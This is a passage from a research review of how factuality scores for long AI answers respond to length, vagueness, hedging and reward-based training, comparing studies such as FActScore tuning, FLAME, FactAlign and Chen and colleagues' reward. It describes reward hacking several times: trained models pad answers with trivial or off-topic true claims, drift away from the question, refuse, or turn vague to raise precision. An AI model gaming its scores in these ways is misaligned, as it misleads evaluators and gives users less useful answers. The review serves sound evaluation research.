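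The gain in precision is harder to interpret, because the newer version may have dropped its least certain claims or may just have stopped before the details that models tend to get wrong. On the questions asking for simple explanations, the shorter answers were less precise, at 61.9% compared with 67.8%. The two versions may also differ in ways other than length. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the length or wording of an answer while keeping the model and the question the same.

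## Controlled studies of length, vagueness and hedging

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of length alone by changing the number of words requested while keeping the model and questions the same. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The paper's checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page and, if the page didn't support it, with the results of one Google search. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

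Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words. Asking for 100 words instead of 500 cut the error rate on biographies from 9.5% to 5.5% with no change in the model's knowledge.

The short biographies also contain much less information. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many unsupported ones. If the longer text also contains everything in the shorter one, the second hundred words have a precision of about 90%, and the next three hundred about 89%. Most of the fall in precision would then come from the difference between the first hundred words and the rest, not from a steady decline.

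### Why longer answers are less precise

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The researchers made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the text scored 91.2%, slightly above the 90.8% it scored after the original sentence. A claim directly after an unsupported one was somewhat more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared for claims further on.

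The second possible cause was that models become less accurate as the text they have already written gets longer. GPT-4o wrote a section of 100 to about 400 words on a person's early life, then a section of fixed length on their career. The precision of the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The third was that the model runs out of facts it knows well, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion". They compared texts with 400 words on one part of a person's life to texts with 200 words on each of two parts. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

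They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. The evidence is indirect, since they couldn't observe which facts GPT-4o had learned, and they tested only that model. But the explanation fits their examples. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated the start of his term as a chief justice to February 2010, while the 200-word version wrongly gave 2009.

If they are right, short answers score higher because the model leaves out what it is least sure of. A careful human writer would do the same, so higher precision in a short answer isn't in itself a sign of gaming, but it isn't a sign of greater knowledge either.

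### Replacing a detail with a broader claim

A model that is unsure of a detail can also keep the claim and make it less precise. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to control how much less precise. (All three also worked on Core, the filter for trivial and repeated claims.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a model the same question 100 times.
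2. Group answers with the same meaning, and treat the largest group as the model's original answer.
3. Add the groups closest in meaning to that answer until the set covers a chosen share of the 100 answers. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
4. Have GPT-4o write a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others.

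Covering a larger share of the answers produces a broader claim. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claim went from "Kiev" to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine. The researchers used questions with known answers to find the share needed for a given level of accuracy. Their statistical method, an extension of conformal prediction, guarantees with high probability that answers to similar new questions will reach that level too.

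Jiang, Liu and Van Durme tested the procedure on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. They changed the grading so that it didn't penalize answers for being less specific than the reference answer. Accuracy rose as the claims covered more of the sampled answers, and a small Llama model ended up with higher accuracy than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2% in the original SimpleQA evaluation. The small model hadn't learned anything new, and ranking by accuracy alone would be misleading about which model has more factual knowledge.

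The researchers then trained a model to rewrite claims in this way and applied it to biographies. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level they show. For a less well-known person, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate". The first rewrite is still useful, but the second gives the reader almost no information and doesn't follow from the original date.

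Rewriting raised the biographies' FActScore even with Core filtering the claims. This supports the earlier point that Core removes trivial claims but gives full credit to vague ones.

### Measuring the lost detail

Accuracy alone can't show how much detail a rewrite has cost. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure this by counting how many subjects of the same kind a claim would fit. If E is the number of all such subjects and E_c is the number that fit claim c, the information in the claim is

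I(c) = 1 − log(E_c) / log(E)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28. "Is a person" is true of everyone listed, so its value is 0. The information in a text is the sum of the values of its distinct claims, so repeating a claim or adding one that is true of everyone does not increase it.

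Goren and colleagues ask the model how confident it is in each claim. If its confidence is below a threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly broad versions, and they keep the most specific one that passes. They compared this with deleting the uncertain claims, using five models and a range of thresholds. When both methods retained the same amount of information, broadening gave a lower error rate. Averaged over the range that both methods covered, the relative reduction was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

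The measure also counts the information in false claims, which is a weakness. If a draft gives the wrong birthplace and the rewrite gives only the right country, the measure records a loss of information, even though the only information lost was false.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving credit only for supported detail. Its method, a form of claim-level specificity control, either keeps a claim's original wording, uses one broader version, or leaves the claim out. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year, the method can keep Geneva and drop the year.

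A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports the original wording of a claim and the broader wording. The method keeps the original if its score passes one threshold, uses the broader wording if its score passes a second, and otherwise omits the claim. In the calibrated version, the researchers choose the thresholds using separate data. They consider only pairs of thresholds for which they can be fairly sure that less than 10% of the remaining claims are unsupported, and pick the pair that best balances supported detail against errors.

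The test used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. In the table, the "supported detail" score gives 1 point to each supported claim in its original wording and 0.6 to each one in its broader wording, then divides the total by the number of claims in the original answers. The number of broadened claims is derived from the published figures.

| Version of the answers | Claims kept | Claims broadened | Precision | Supported detail |
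|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11,705 | 0 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Uncertain claims deleted | 10,823 | 0 | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Specificity control, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | about 2,100 | 99.3% | 85.8% |
| Specificity control, calibrated | 11,085 | about 260 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

The calibrated version removed most of the errors while losing almost no supported detail. But it broadened only about 260 claims and deleted 620, so most of the gain in precision probably came from deletion. Simply deleting uncertain claims did nearly as well.

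The version with fixed thresholds had the highest precision in the table and broadened about eight times as many claims as the calibrated version. Anyone choosing by precision alone would pick the version with the least supported detail. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy, and recommend reporting precision with retained and supported detail.

The weight of 0.6 is a rough estimate, however. A broader version of a claim gets the same credit whether it drops the day from a date or gives only the century.

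### Leaving uncertain claims out

*Factuality on Demand* trains a model to meet a requested level of precision by leaving out claims. The researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies, then asked it whether each claim was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They removed claims one by one, lowest confidence first, until the rest reached the target precision. Stopping there kept as much content as this order of removal allowed. GPT-4 then merged the remaining claims into readable text. The researchers trained Mistral on 3,302 such examples, with targets from 10% to 100%.

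The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the requested level.

| Method | At least 80% supported | At least 90% supported | 100% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target stated in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target stated in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting, a target of 100%, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies were fully supported, compared with none of the untrained model's. Oddly, the trained model met the 100% target more often than the 90% target. A fully supported biography meets both, so users who wanted 90% would have been better off asking for 100%. The model may have written much less when the target was 100%.

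The paper also plots precision against the number of claims per biography. At about 90% precision, the trained model's biographies contained more claims than those of the untrained model given the same instruction. However, the two curves are close together, and the count includes trivial claims. Removing the least certain claims first also tends to leave the safest ones, such as a person's nationality and profession, so the method can raise the share of near-trivial claims even though it never adds padding.

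*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason before they answer. Its method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then rely only on the reliable ones. GPT-5 created the training answers by editing existing ones, with instructions to soften or omit anything that depended on an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000, this editing alone raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

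After training, Qwen3-14B's average precision on five benchmarks rose from 62.7% to 72.5%. Recall, measured against a target number of supported claims, fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%, although the answers were 61% shorter. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't compromise informativeness, but this recall measure is weak evidence for that because it ignores true claims beyond the target. The missing text may have been mostly errors and filler, or may have included many true claims.

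In another test, the researchers switched some of the reliability labels at random. Answers got longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable, so the labels affect how much the model writes. GPT-5 could either soften or omit a claim, and the results don't show how much of the gain came from softening and how much from omitting.

### How scores treat hedged claims

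There is less evidence on hedging than on length or vagueness. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for uncertainty in long answers, notes that little research has examined how accurately models express uncertainty about individual claims. No published experiment seems to have scored the same answers with and without hedges under FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore. That would be the most direct test of whether adding "possibly" raises a score.

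In *LoGU*, the most useful related study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to admit uncertainty within a long answer. They checked the claims in each model's answers and rewrote some of the false ones as statements such as "I am not sure when she was born". In a second stage, the models learned to prefer these answers to ones that expressed doubt about true claims and left the false ones unchanged.

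Yang and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and refuted claims, leaving out hedged ones. The table compares this score with a stricter one that counts every hedged claim as unsupported, calculated from the average claim counts they report for Mistral-7B.

| Prompts | Before training | After training, hedges left out | After training, hedges counted as unsupported |
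|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 38.8% | 65.4% | about 49% |
| LongFact | 86.2% | 91.3% | about 75% |
| WildHallucinations | 71.5% | 84.4% | about 70% |

On biographies, the model's score improved whether hedges were counted as errors or left out. On the other two sets, the score rose or fell depending on the method. Counting "I am not sure" as an error is too harsh, since the statement may be true. But a score that leaves hedges out doesn't reflect the drop in correct claims per answer, from 17.7 to 12.3 on biographies and from 28.4 to 21.8 on LongFact.

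Yang and colleagues also checked whether the hedges were justified. They turned each hedged claim into a short question, such as "When was she born?", and put it to the same model. They counted a hedge as justified if it was about a specific detail and the model answered the question wrongly. For the trained Mistral model, 80.7% of hedges on biographies were justified, but only 54.6% on LongFact. The model could therefore probably have given many of the facts it hedged on LongFact.

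Readers seem to want some hedges but not too many. Human raters found the answers most helpful when the researchers set the share of uncertain claims in the training data to 20%. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell.

With these hedges, the writer admits that a detail is missing. "She may have been born in 1974" instead gives the detail but expresses doubt about it. The score here depends on whether the extractor keeps the hedging word, as the earlier arithmetic showed. *CREDENCE*'s extraction prompt instructs the model to keep the same modality and never to turn a reported intention into an event. Its automatic check uses a list of reporting verbs, such as "claimed" and "alleged", so it mainly tests attribution and may not detect when the extractor drops a word like "possibly".

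*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studies how AI memory systems turn hearsay into confident facts when they store information. One test compared embeddings, which search systems use to find related text. The claim that Alice is an admin had a similarity of 0.91 or 0.92 to versions with "probably" or "might" added, about the same as to a confident paraphrase (0.90). A fact-checker that searches by embedding would therefore probably find the same evidence for both the hedged and plain claims, and the verdict would depend on how the checking model interprets the hedge. A simple classifier could still use the embeddings to separate hedged from confident claims perfectly.

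A hedge that helps an answer under one kind of scoring could lower its score when a language model rates the whole answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the content was correct.

### When a vaguer claim is the honest one

If a model can reliably give the year of someone's birth but not the day, "born in 1994" is its best answer. An exact date would be a guess, and omitting the birth would leave out correct information. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) makes this argument for short questions. "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers when the question is when Barack Obama was born, but standard tests accept only one level of detail. Yona's benchmark accepts several and scores informativeness as well as accuracy. A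 method that matches the level of detail to the model's uncertainty raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for obscure subjects. Standard tests may therefore underestimate models' knowledge.

A broader claim can also be clearer than a hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme note that readers can't tell exactly how much doubt "likely" expresses, whereas "born in 1994" has a definite meaning. Readers may well prefer broader answers too. When Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare broadened answers with the originals, they generally chose the broadened ones, although the strength of the preference varied between models.

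Whether vagueness is honest or inflates the score depends partly on what the model knew. Suppose two models both write that someone was born in the 1970s. One has no better information, and the other knows the exact date but has learned that decades are safer. No score computed from the text alone can tell them apart, so an evaluator has to question the models, as Yang and colleagues did for hedges. Here, that would mean asking each model for the exact date and checking its answer.

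Even then, a model can be more or less sure of a fact, so a fixed confidence threshold can't suit every use. A model that is 90% sure of a date might reasonably give only the year in a medical record but the full date in a trivia quiz.

The broadening methods produce text that doesn't show when a claim has been made less specific. A reader who sees "I am not sure when she was born" knows that something is missing, but a reader who sees "born in the 1970s" can't tell whether the writer lacked the date or left it out. Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing such changes in high-stakes uses.

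Finally, the evaluation should report how much detail the answer lost. Goren et al. and Huang et al. both do this, but they measure the loss against a more detailed draft. If a model has learned to be vague from the start, the draft is already vague and the measured loss is zero. Comparing the answer with a list of reference facts would reveal a missing date, for example, but it would penalize a model that never learned the date as much as one that learned it but left it out.

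No current metric covers all three points. Plain precision, F1@K and Core cover none of them. Combining a measure of supported detail with follow-up questions to the model would come closest, but this takes more computation than scoring the text alone and requires access to the model that wrote it.

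## Training experiments that reward factual precision

Developers can also use a factuality score to train a model in two ways. With preference pairs, they sample and score several answers to a prompt, then fine-tune the model to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. With online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training. If four answers to a prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Neither method accounts for why an answer scored well, so if the best answer got its 0.9 through padding, the model learns to pad. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure.

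### Early factuality tuning

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to build preference pairs. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and preferred the one with the higher score in every pair. They also tried a version that doesn't need Wikipedia, in which they turned each claim into a question, asked a model the question 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one.

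The table shows results for biographies of 59 other people.

| Model and training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama-1 7B, FActScore pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| Llama-1 7B, confidence pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, FActScore pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
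| Llama-2 7B, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

Training on FActScore pairs increased the number of correct claims as well as precision, so rewarding precision doesn't always make answers less detailed. Training on the model's confidence reduced the number of correct claims, as one would expect if the model kept mainly the facts it was surest of.

Human raters confirmed that accuracy had improved. They scored the Llama-1 biographies at 58% before training and 85% after, compared with 67% and 92% under FActScore. But the raters also counted facts and errors, so adding trivial true claims would have raised their percentages too. Tian and colleagues found that essentially every claim in the biographies was relevant to the person, but a trivial claim such as "she is a person" would also count as relevant. They also noticed that the trained models wrote simpler, less conversational sentences,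 and that some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general instructions, using the much larger Llama-2 70B. It compared models trained on preference pairs chosen for helpfulness, for factual precision, or for both. The table's win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained only for helpfulness.

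| Preference pairs | Win rate | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Precision | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Training for helpfulness added more incorrect claims than correct ones. Training for precision removed some of each and produced biographies 22% shorter than those of the helpfulness-trained model. Lin and colleagues turned off FActScore's length penalty because they expected the helpfulness test to catch answers with too little detail. They also discarded pairs of answers from the precision training data if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

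They trained their final model first on its own answers to factual questions, then on both kinds of pairs. It reached a FActScore of 47.9% and a win rate of 51.2%. It tended to give detailed answers about well-known subjects and shorter ones about obscure subjects such as Marianne McAndrew, for whom the model trained only for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography with many errors.

The claim that this training doesn't reduce helpfulness now looks less certain than it did in 2024. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained the 70B models and again found higher precision, but the win rate was only 37.7%. The researchers had to replace reward models that Lin and colleagues hadn't released, and they used a newer judge, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

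### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues moved from preference pairs to online reinforcement learning. One obstacle was that VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. They ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds.

For an answer in the required format, with its reasoning and final text marked separately, their reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

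F is the number of supported claims (the same as S), and T is the total number of claims (the same as N). W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ the weight given to relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also penalizes very short answers. One true claim earns 0.5, five earn 0.83 and twenty earn 0.95. Beyond twenty claims, the effect is small, and the rule for adding a claim is almost the same as under plain precision. A new claim raises this term's expected value when its chance of passing exceeds F/(T + 1), so a trivial truth still raises the reward.

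The second term rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, a new claim needs a 73% chance of passing to be worth adding under the first term alone. With natural logarithms, setting λ to 0.01 lowers this threshold only to 72%, but setting it to 0.1 lowers it to 65%, so a heavy weight on detail makes some guesses worthwhile.

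The third term is meant to keep the answer helpful and on topic. The judge during training was the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Chen and colleagues started from. It wrote its own answer to the question and then picked the better of the two. With μ set to 0.1, winning this comparison raised the reward as much as ten percentage points of precision did.

Chen and colleagues added the relevance term because of answers they had seen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

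The formula rewards this kind of drift when a model knows little about the subject. An "I don't know" contains no claims, so it gets nothing from the first two terms. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found similar answers after training a model with the first term alone. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. A relevance term worth at most 0.1 can't make an honest refusal score higher than either answer.

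Such claims can also be informative, so Core would probably keep many of them. VITAL is better suited to filtering them out because it scores only the claims most important to the question.

### What happened when each term was removed

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. They evaluated the trained models with the original VeriScore, and GPT-4o judged the win rate against the untrained model.

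| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
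| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this table, rewarding precision alone increased the average number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell by only 12%, because the average answer lost 12 unsupported claims and gained 6.5 supported ones. These results contrast with researchers' common warning that precision rewards shorten answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, cites Chen and colleagues, among others, for the point that precision-only rewards favor short, less detailed answers.

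The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped to keep answers from getting shorter, since it lowers the reward for answers with only one or two claims. But it can't explain much of the increase in supported claims. Going from 24 true claims to 30, with no false ones, raises the first term by less than 0.01, while replacing doubtful claims with safe ones raises it far more.

Safe claims aren't always useful. The win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. On closer inspection, they found the model was including more general statements that were true but less relevant, though they don't report how many.

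The counts fit that explanation. The run with the detail term produced 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the run that rewarded only precision, and 0.4 more unsupported ones. If these claims were just added to otherwise unchanged answers, about 95% of them were supported, a much higher rate than for the rest of the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers become less precise as a model runs out of facts it knows well, so a model that adds this much detail while becoming more precise is probably adding easy claims.

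The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Chen and colleagues use this version as their main model. Part of the higher win rate is unsurprising, because the training reward included a similar comparison with the same untrained model, though with a weaker judge.

Putting ten times as much weight on detail brought the problem back. Answers then contained 44.2 supported claims, 88% more than before training, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Unsupported claims also rose to 17.0, as expected from the lower threshold for guesses. The relevance term limits drift only as long as the other terms don't outweigh it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports a related problem in which models rewarded for staying faithful to retrieved documents learn to copy them, and common defenses only shift the reward hacking to another form.

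Even the main model's answers contain some filler. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented many details, including that the logician Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out most such details and correctly gave 1736 as the founding year, but it gave both the year and the address twice and added that the hospital is "equipped to handle emergency situations". This is still a clear improvement for a reader, since repeated or obvious details are less of a problem than false ones.

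### Supervised and preference training

Chen and colleagues also trained models without online reinforcement learning, starting with supervised fine-tuning. For each of 3,000 prompts, they sampled ten answers with written-out reasoning, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate it. Fine-tuning raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

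Choosing the most precise of several answers favors short ones, even when they are no more accurate on average. If each claim independently has a 60% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has an 8% chance of being entirely correct, and one with twenty claims has almost none. Short answers are also more likely to be entirely wrong, but this doesn't matter when only the best of ten is kept. The new reasoning format may also have helped shorten the answers.

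Next, they trained the supervised model further on preference pairs. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, but only if the two answers' lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without this condition, the preferred answers tended to be shorter, and the model learned to write much shorter answers.

Matching the lengths prevented the loss of detail, but quality still fell. Precision rose to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, slightly more than before any training, while the win rate fell to 37.8%, from 51.0% after supervised training alone. Brevity alone doesn't explain a low win rate, because the supervised model gave the fewest supported claims and still won about half of its comparisons. Ranking the two models only by precision and the number of supported claims would put the less helpful one first.

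The main online model matched the preference-trained model's precision, made more supported claims, and had a win rate almost 17 points higher. The two models differ in more than training method, because the preference pairs didn't account for relevance. The online model trained only for precision is a closer comparison, and its win rate was 43.5%. On these figures, about 6 of the 17 points came with the change of method and the other 11 with the addition of the relevance term.

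### Models that avoid errors by saying less

The main problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) was that answers became shorter. For long answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues used a stricter reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to another 0.2 for low information density, as judged by a language model. An answer that was sufficient but had no extra details lost the full 0.2 for density, while a rich, comprehensive one had no density penalty.

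This penalty is too small to offset the advantage of a short answer. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, a five-claim answer is fully correct 86% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.66 even after the full density penalty. A rich answer with twenty claims is fully correct only 54% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.54. Plain precision would give both answers an expected score of 0.97.

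Wang and colleagues trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on questions about supplied documents, on biographies and on LongFact. Each table cell shows the value before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that passed.

| Model and task | Claims per answer | Claims that passed | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
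| MiMo, supplied documents | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen, supplied documents | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Precision rose in every row, but the number of supported claims fell in all but one. The losses were largest for questions about supplied documents. Those documents contained the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain why the models wrote less. On LongFact, Qwen's answers lost about six supported claims and two unsupported ones.

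Qwen's biographies are the exception, with both higher precision and more supported claims. This result may not be stable. In another version of the training, which scored only the model's final answer and not its reasoning, the biographies averaged 5.2 claims, of which 52.2%, or about 2.7, were supported.

Some of the improvement also came from refusals. Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the biography prompts. The share of responses without any false claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts a refusal as fully correct, so perhaps 14 percentage points of the 44.2% came from actual biographies. Declining to write about an unfamiliar person is often the right choice, but it is a different achievement from writing an accurate biography.

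The researchers describe overly brief or uninformative answers as reward hacking and tried two other countermeasures. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this did not increase the number of claims much. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the untrained model's longer ones contained so many errors, even though the judge had been told to ignore accuracy.

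The other countermeasure rewarded the model according to how many claims it made compared with the untrained model. Answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The ratio includes false claims as well as true ones, so it rewards guessing. Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims, so it doesn't directly reward errors, but it still rewards padding. Wang and colleagues conclude that no version fully resolved the conflict and that the choice depends on whether users prefer accuracy or detail.

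The order in which the models learned may help explain the result. On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy did not clearly rise until the error rate had leveled off. Withholding a doubtful answer seems to be easier to learn than finding the right one.

### Automatic judges and small models

Chen and colleagues report no human ratings, which they considered too expensive. Their evidence that answers became more accurate comes from VeriScore, and their evidence that answers stayed helpful comes from GPT-4o. They used different models to check claims during training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model just exploited one checker's mistakes. But both checks give full credit to true claims that are trivial or off topic, so changing the checking model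 doesn't test for that problem.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes a small human check, which suggests that the automatic judgments are weakest when they reject or remove claims. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The language model that filtered out irrelevant claims was correct on 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Automatic estimates of how much filler an answer contains are therefore probably too high.

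The same researchers tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' training, but they used about a tenth of the steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual prompts, and the number of supported claims fell. In the original study, precision rose by about 20 points on each. The new result doesn't refute the original, because the training was so much shorter.

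It also gives mixed evidence on filler. Answers with more true but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, so the model had an incentive to add them. Yet among the methods that wrote long answers, this one had the lowest share of biographies with such claims. When irrelevant claims were removed, the trained model's precision fell slightly more than the untrained model's on general prompts, but less on biographies.

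Chen and colleagues' ablation covers only one 8B model, with one result per setting, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues used a VeriScore-based reward from the same work as a baseline for several models. The average F1 score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Gains on one small model therefore don't reliably carry over to others of similar size.

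Much more accurate models may also respond to the reward differently. Padding raises their precision less, and a new detail must be more likely to be true to avoid lowering it, so the reward could push them more toward leaving out uncertain but useful facts than toward adding easy ones. None of these experiments tested a model accurate enough to show whether this happens.

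## Training experiments with coverage, necessity or all-or-nothing rewards

A precision reward gives credit for a true claim whether or not the reader needs it, and it doesn't penalize omissions. Researchers have tried four designs that address one or both problems. FactAlign rewards answers that come close to a target number of supported claims, and KLCF rewards coverage of a prepared checklist. Binary retrieval-augmented reward gives credit only to answers with no errors. FORK rewards coverage but treats unnecessary sentences like false ones.

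### FactAlign: a target number of claims

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, trained small models on their own answers, each labeled good or bad. An answer was good if its F1@100, which requires 100 supported claims for full recall, was above 0.75. They also labeled individual sentences, counting one as good only if the evidence supported every claim in it. After each round of training, the updated model wrote the answers for the next.

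Under the F1@K formula, an answer passes the threshold with 61 claims if all are true, or with 89 if 80% are true. The claims don't have to be different, so an answer that states one true fact in 61 ways would earn the label "good".

The table shows results on LongFact before and after training.

| Model | Precision | Claims per answer | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 61.7 → 86.5 |
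| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 |

Gemma's precision rose by only 2 points. Calculated from the averages, its recall rose from about 51% to about 95%, so nearly all of its gain in F1@100 came from writing more. Its average answer gained about 56 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones. Llama 3 already wrote more than 100 claims per answer, and its gain came more from precision.

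In one published example, the trained model's answer about the Hague Conventions got a high score of 78.9 with 65 claims, almost exactly what the formula gives if all 65 are supported. But the answer lists a convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants", which doesn't exist, and says four times that one or more of the conventions have been used in various situations or conflicts.

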